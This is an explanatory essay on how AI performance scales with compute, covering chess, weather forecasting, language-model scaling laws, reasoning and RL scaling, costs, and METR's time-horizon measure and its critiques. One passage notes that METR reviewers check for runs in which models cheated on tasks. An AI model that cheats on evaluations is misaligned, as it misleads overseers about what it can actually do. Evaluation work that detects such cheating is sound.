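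In protein folding, using more compute with the same method improved results very little. Thompson and colleagues analysed tests by the Rosetta@home project, which borrows idle computers from volunteers. They write that ten times the compute improved scores by 3% to 8%, but the coefficients in their table are a tenth of that, at 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. If the table is correct, most of the 6.7 points in their main result came from better methods.

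### Departures from the old curves

AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures and on the sequences of related proteins, had a median score of about 92 in the 2020 protein contest. Rosetta's scores for the hardest proteins started at about 32 and rose by 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so no conceivable computer could have raised them to AlphaFold's level. The five-point regression includes the gain from this change of method in the return to compute. The maximum score is 100, so future gains on this measure must be small.

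Chess programs have also become far more efficient. *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025), an enthusiast's blog post, estimates that Stockfish 17.1 plays at a rating of about 2,900 when it examines 100 positions per second. Deep Blue examined 200 million per second. The reduction in compute is smaller than the ratio of these two speeds, because Stockfish now evaluates each position with a neural network, which takes more arithmetic.

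The best chess programs may be approaching perfect play, beyond which neither their ratings nor their odds of winning can rise. Felten notes that a player who errs on 1% of moves plays about half of all 50-move games without a mistake. Even a perfect opponent can only draw those games, so the player scores at least 25% overall and is rated at most about 200 points lower. From the low error rates of the best programs, the computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600. Stockfish had reached 3,547 by July 2021.

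Weather forecasting has departed most clearly from its earlier relationship between computing power and accuracy. In December 2025, NOAA began running the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), which learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. AIGFS adapts Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. NOAA (2025) reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical model and is generally more accurate, although it predicts tropical cyclone intensity somewhat less well. Under the earlier relationship, such a cut in computing power would have made temperature forecasts about 0.8°F less accurate.

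A NOAA scientist told CBS News that the 0.3% figure leaves out training. But training need not take much energy. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) estimates that training GraphCast took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a British household uses in a year. The larger omission is the computing used to produce the training data, a record of past weather that physical models reconstructed from observations. The learned models therefore depend on decades of earlier computing. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) predicts that physical models will remain necessary for producing such data and checking the learned models.

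The new method gives much better forecasts for the same compute, but further increases in scale may bring only small returns. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a learned model that needed less than three days of training on one graphics processor. In tests, a version with 3.3 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) had about 5% less error. This is a single comparison, and it uses model size in place of compute. If it reflects a power law, the exponent is about 0.04, close to the 0.02 to 0.04 that Thompson and colleagues found for NOAA's physical models.

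## Scaling laws: what more computing power buys in language models

Researchers can measure returns to compute more directly in language models than in chess or weather forecasting, because they can train hundreds of models that differ only in size, data and compute. They usually measure a model's performance by its loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6.

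### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They found three power laws:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095, L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, C the compute, and N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants. Each law holds when the other factors are plentiful. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, doubling the data by 6%, and doubling the compute by 3%. In the formulas, loss keeps falling toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must level off before then.

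They also worked out how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice and built ever larger models, training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, based on more than 400 training runs at DeepMind, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

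Their formula for loss has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the small size of Kaplan's models and partly on the schedule by which Kaplan's team made smaller adjustments to the model as training went on. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's result by copying that team's training settings and way of counting parameters, which suggests that such choices caused the difference.

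The 2022 formula also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. It implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original implied about 70. Many developers now use far more text per parameter than either ratio, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

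If developers divide their compute optimally, the two removable terms combine into K·C^(−κ), the form Lu uses. The exponent κ is the product of those two terms' exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.18 in the corrected formula. The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 |
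| 10^25 | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| 10^27 | 0.04 | 1.86 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes slightly more than half of the removable loss that remains, so the total loss falls by less each time. The table's lower rows assume far more compute than was used in the experiments the formula is based on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions become less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of compute.

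### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought in January 2025, Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. He defines a model's accuracy as the reciprocal of its loss. Under Kaplan's law, accuracy then grows with compute to the power 0.05, so halving the loss, which doubles accuracy, takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute. Ord writes that in most fields, people would take such a need for resources as proof that an approach was scaling badly.

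His arithmetic is correct for Kaplan's formula, but the exponent of 0.05 depends on leaving out the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law without a floor. With a floor, the exponent for the loss above it rises to 0.18, and halving that part of the loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of a million times. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by using a formula with a floor and models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

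Because of the floor, total loss also falls more slowly with compute than Ord's figure implies. A model trained with 10^21 FLOP has a predicted loss of 2.31, and no amount of compute can halve that, because 1.155 is below the floor. Ord notes that Hoffmann's curve bends away from a power law in this direction.

Returns therefore look good or bad depending on which part of the loss one counts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the removable loss halves about every two and a half years, and its reciprocal grows exponentially. But researchers do not know the floor precisely enough to say how much removable loss is left. The two estimates of the floor, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by more than all the removable loss the corrected formula predicts at 10^25 FLOP.

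A more basic objection is that loss doesn't measure how useful a language model is. By Kaplan's formula, the 5,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 lowers the loss by only 35%. Yet GPT-2 tended to become incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 passed professional exams. Ord accepts that practical benefits and revenue may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader of his essays cites an OpenAI argument that the value of better models rises exponentially along with their cost, and asks whether anyone has evidence of how value depends on capability. The scaling laws cannot provide that evidence because they don't include a measure of value.

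### Small gains and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, generalise the earlier calculation in which a machine could complete about twice as many steps each time its error rate halved. If mistakes are again independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete H steps with probability s, where

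H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement would raise its score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

To measure this, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required neither knowledge nor planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns to size, although they compared at most four sizes of any one model.

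When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the task length. This length is inversely proportional to the error per step. If that error fell at the same rate as the removable loss, with an exponent of 0.18, the length would grow with compute to the power 0.18, and doubling the length would take about 50 times the compute. Fast growth in task length therefore requires errors to fall much faster than loss, through better training methods or longer reasoning.

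Earlier errors also make later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason in writing before answering did not. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

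### What better algorithms change

Ord also argues that better algorithms have not improved the way AI scales. The threefold yearly gains that Epoch AI estimates lower the constant in the scaling law but do not change its exponent, so halving the loss again still takes the same multiple of compute.

Some improvements save a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculated how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. The factor grew with the size of the run, approximately as a power law above 10^23 FLOP, so a comparison at small scale would have missed most of the benefit.

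Even improvements in the constant can sustain progress if they keep coming. Lu argues that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency, much as the chip industry relied on Moore's law. He separates the compute in the scaling law, which he calls logical compute, from the energy and hardware that developers need to supply it. If the yearly resource budget stays constant and efficiency doubles r times a year, the removable loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value, is

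X(t) = (1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r·ln 2))^(−κ).

With Lu's value of 0.063 for κ, ten years of training at constant efficiency lower the removable loss by 14%. If efficiency doubles every two years, the reduction is 25%. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and at that rate the reduction is 31%.

These numbers depend strongly on κ. Lu's value is much smaller than the one his formula gives with Hoffmann's exponents. With the corrected value of 0.18, efficiency that doubles every two years would lower the removable loss by about 55% in a decade. His main conclusion holds for either value, since a company with a fixed budget can keep its compute growing exponentially only by becoming exponentially more efficient. So far, companies have relied more on increasing their spending than on improving efficiency.

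### From loss to test scores

Researchers usually predict a larger model's test score in two steps. They first fit a power law with a floor to the loss, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the second step as sensitive to the settings of the fitting procedure, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several recent papers in which such forecasts failed.

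*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the score directly to compute, without using the loss. It models −ln Q as a power law in compute, where Q is the share of correct answers after correcting for lucky guesses. If multiplying compute by some factor halves −ln Q, a model that starts at 6% rises to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% with each further multiplication by that factor. The gains in percentage points first grow and then shrink, although the same power law holds throughout.

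Language models' scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then climb steeply. In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues called abilities that appear this way emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A metric based on the share of correct tokens would show steady progress.

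This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two exams by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure.

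The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* argues that Schaeffer's definition of a jump is too strict. Under that definition, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not count as emergence.

Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer has little use for one with nine correct digits, so a jump in the score can be a real jump in usefulness even if the model improved steadily. But the jump happens only once, and the acceleration ends as the score nears its maximum. A forecaster who extrapolated from the steep part of the curve would wrongly expect the acceleration to continue.

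The flat part can mislead in the opposite direction, because it shows no sign of the coming rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to solve this problem by adding hints to the test questions and measuring how well small models do with different amounts of help. It then fits one curve that relates performance to both compute and hints, and uses it to predict how well the largest models will do without hints.

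### A wall at 95%?

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, to argue that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence. Shukla draws an S-curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, and treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for general intelligence. The curve reaches 90% at 10^25 FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10^25. Ten times the compute adds 12 percentage points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

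This score has a ceiling, so it must level off eventually, and the curve would look the same whether models had stopped improving or the test had become too easy for them. If we count errors instead, the returns in Shukla's figures even look high. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% takes 5.6 times the compute, an exponent of 0.4. If compute grows fivefold a year, errors would halve in about 13 months.

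The curve also has a weak basis. Two points cannot determine the shape of an S-curve, and Anthropic has not published the compute behind one of them. Shukla takes the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula, where it describes returns to parameters, but the exponent for compute is about half as large.

Harder tests still separate models clearly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports results from ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by trial and error. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and its successor Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. These scores do not show how much of the gain came from compute, but MMLU-Pro could not have shown such a large difference between two models near its maximum score.

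### What longer thinking buys

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason at greater length or try a problem many times. They often plot the results with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where a straight line means logarithmic returns. Ord warns in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, on the Forethought site, that such charts mislead readers because they make exponential growth in compute look steady.

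OpenAI's results for its reasoning models o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles that most people find easy, show the problem. The best version of o1 scored 32% and the best version of o3 scored 88%. Many readers took the difference for a few months' progress, but the larger o3 run used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the smallest o1 run. That o3 run was initially estimated to cost about $3,000 per puzzle, whereas an untrained person would solve one for $3. ARC later raised its estimate for the cheaper o3 run from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and Ord (2025) therefore presumes that the expensive run cost about $30,000 per puzzle.

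Ord recommends comparing whole curves to judge a new model fairly. If the curve only moves to the left, the computing power needed for any given score has fallen by a constant factor. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, is a larger advance.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that on many tests of reasoning, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The odds go from 4 to 1 against success to 4 to 1 in favour, a 16-fold improvement. They therefore grow in proportion to compute to the power 0.6, the same exponent as in the historical data on chess.

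### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models acquire this ability partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In RL, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Ord estimates that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in computing power as inference does to achieve the same gain.

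| Kind of compute | Increase that raises a score from 20% to 80% | Gain per tenfold increase | Increase equivalent to one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Not estimated | Not estimated | 100-fold |
| Inference | 100-fold | 30 points | 1,000-fold |
| RL | 10,000-fold | 15 points | 1,000,000-fold |

The likely reason is that RL gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, every token of text provides a correction. In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates in *The Scaling Series* that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

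Scaling RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because companies started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL adds only 10%. Once the two cost the same, as they apparently did for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, ten times as much RL multiplies the whole training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the cheap gains from scaling RL were nearly used up. In a later discussion of his essays, he expects companies to return partly to pretraining and then scale all three kinds of compute together.

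His figures are rough because he read the slopes from OpenAI charts that have no numbers on the horizontal axis, and the RL estimates rest mainly on one mathematics competition. Experiments with published data give more detail but do not yet settle how far the returns extend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured success on 1,000 problems not used in training, and fitted an S-curve with a ceiling that depends on the training method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both described the observed range well. The S-curve predicts that further RL will soon achieve little, while the straight line predicts steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute.

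Much of the benefit of RL comes from making longer reasoning useful. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was built on, and found that Sonnet 3.7's score on competition mathematics rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. RL also raised the score at a fixed length, but the longer answers contributed more. Longer answers cost the company more every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

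### The price of a given result

The cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. According to the AI Index, an annual report on the field cited by Lu, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Ord assumed a much slower rate, about fourfold a year from better algorithms and hardware together, and so expected o3's performance on ARC-AGI to take about five years to become 1,000 times cheaper. The price fell faster than Ord expected. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same kind of puzzles for about $12 each.

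A falling price does not by itself mean that the best models can do more. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) distinguishes how well a model scores on a fixed budget from how much money it needs to reach a given score. The second can be measured only for scores the model can reach, so studies of falling prices track tasks that models could already do.

Costs rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data on software tasks to calculate the cost of an AI agent for each hour of human work it replaces. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on tasks that take two hours. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much, which implies an elasticity of task length with respect to cost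 of about 0.3. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Ord cautions that the data cover few models and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that includes cost in its definition. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

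METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR values at roughly $2,500.

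It then let six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, spending up to about $10,000 on each over five days. The runs gave expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress that repeated measurements confirmed. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to adopt but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

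The newer agents' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending. Human contributors did better. As they cut the record from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% gain in speed cost about the same, which means that speed grew roughly exponentially with spending. METR doubts that this would hold over a much wider range. It says the agents' returns diminish because they can find only certain kinds of improvement and run out of them, so paying for a second run does not yield the same gain again.

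The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The agents ran many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of their costs in most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would have made the agents cheaper without letting them find much more.

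The experiment measured agents working alone, although most researchers use AI as an assistant. It also left out models that were already out when The Decoder reported on it, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps on average and wastes less effort on dead ends. Fewer steps would mainly lower the agent's costs, whereas finding new kinds of improvement would let it keep gaining from larger budgets.

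## Time horizons: a measure that has grown exponentially

The strongest evidence that AI capability has grown exponentially comes from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a test score, because tasks can always be longer. The time horizon of the best models rose about 70,000-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly a working week in late 2026.

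### How METR measures a time horizon

METR used one set of 228 tasks for most of 2026. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program to run on a graphics processor, so that it tests trading strategies on past data faster. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the result is right.

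To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people start with much less background than someone who does similar work every day, so their times probably overstate how long an expert would need. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

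Each model then attempts every task several times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The 50% horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) uses the same curve to derive the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

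A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a system in which every repair reveals a new fault.

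### The trend and its revisions

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

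In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows METR's doubling times before and after the change, and the equivalent yearly growth.

| Models released | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
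| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both task sets give the same doubling time since 2019, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the new tasks made growth look faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore greatly affects the estimated growth rate, though growth is exponential in every row.

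Part of the speed-up after 2023 may come from the tasks that models were passing at the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve that relates the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

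Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

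The online post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential follows almost automatically from the fitted curve. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each additional task a model solves multiplies its horizon. The arithmetic is correct, but the method would show a flat line if new models solved no additional tasks. Exponential growth depends on models continuing to solve tasks that take people several times as long as the ones before.

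### Measurements beyond 16 hours

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a test can establish an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails.

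The shape of the curve also matters more when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its midpoint toward shorter tasks. Noise in the task times probably inflates the highest horizons as well, because the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers recent horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be between 0 and 60%.

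In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Even in the enlarged set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

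In November 2026, METR published results from a new test set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. The week-long horizon fits the earlier trend of doubling every 131 days well. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025 would grow to 34 hours in a year.

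### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

The length of tasks a model can complete can grow exponentially even while its accuracy barely changes. The table extends a calculation by Sinha and colleagues to higher accuracy and greater reliability. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the task.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
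|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

The first improvement in accuracy is 0.9 percentage points and the second only 0.09, but each makes the horizon ten times longer. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute. This would satisfy the third premise of the argument from compute, even though accuracy on single steps would level off.

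In 2025 Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data by replacing steps with time. In his half-life model, an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a task would take a person, so its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds.

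The half-life model predicts that an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 puts the 80% horizon at a little over one hour. Some of this difference comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. In METR's artificial version of the curve without those failures, the 80% horizon was just over 2 hours, compared with the 2.9 hours the half-life model would predict.

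One reason for the remaining difference is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted each of METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours several times. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of a task's length, GPT-5's success rate on each of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. Its success evidently depended heavily on what a task required, not just on the task's length.

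Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, contrary to the assumption that a single error ruins the task. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, see it fail and repair it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Better checking can lengthen the horizon tenfold while accuracy per step stays the same, so we cannot infer from the horizon's growth how fast the error rate per step is falling. Correction works best where mistakes are easy to see, as when a test fails, and without such a signal an agent may build on an early mistake for hours.

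### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to METR's data implies that the exponential phase ended in 2025. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. The best models released around that date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4). An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so this one levels off at roughly three and a half hours.

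Later models soon passed this level. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of almost five hours, within days of the last model in the data. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours three months later, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. When METR excluded the tasks whose text and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon was still over 7 hours.

The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They measured errors in minutes, which makes the few models with long horizons count far more than all the early ones. METR had fitted its curve to logarithms, where an error of 10% counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5.

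They also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for its ability to reason. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's results from November 2026 show no flattening.

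Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has arrived, since their model allows new technologies to start their own S-curves. They prove that a product of a fixed number of staggered S-curves grows more and more slowly as the curves level off. Sustained exponential growth therefore needs a continuing supply of new methods, as in Kurzweil's account of computer hardware. A forecaster using this model has to predict when the next breakthrough will come, and past horizons are little help with that.

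### Unrealistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin doubts that the tasks represent real work at all, and lists several differences that METR itself had pointed out: a computer scores the results, the agent does not have to deal with anyone else, the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake seldom does much harm. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such points. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

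Witkin also criticises the human timings. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had about three successful timings per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. These are good reasons to distrust a statement such as "this model can do three hours of a programmer's work", but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because a bias that changes all the timings by the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged.

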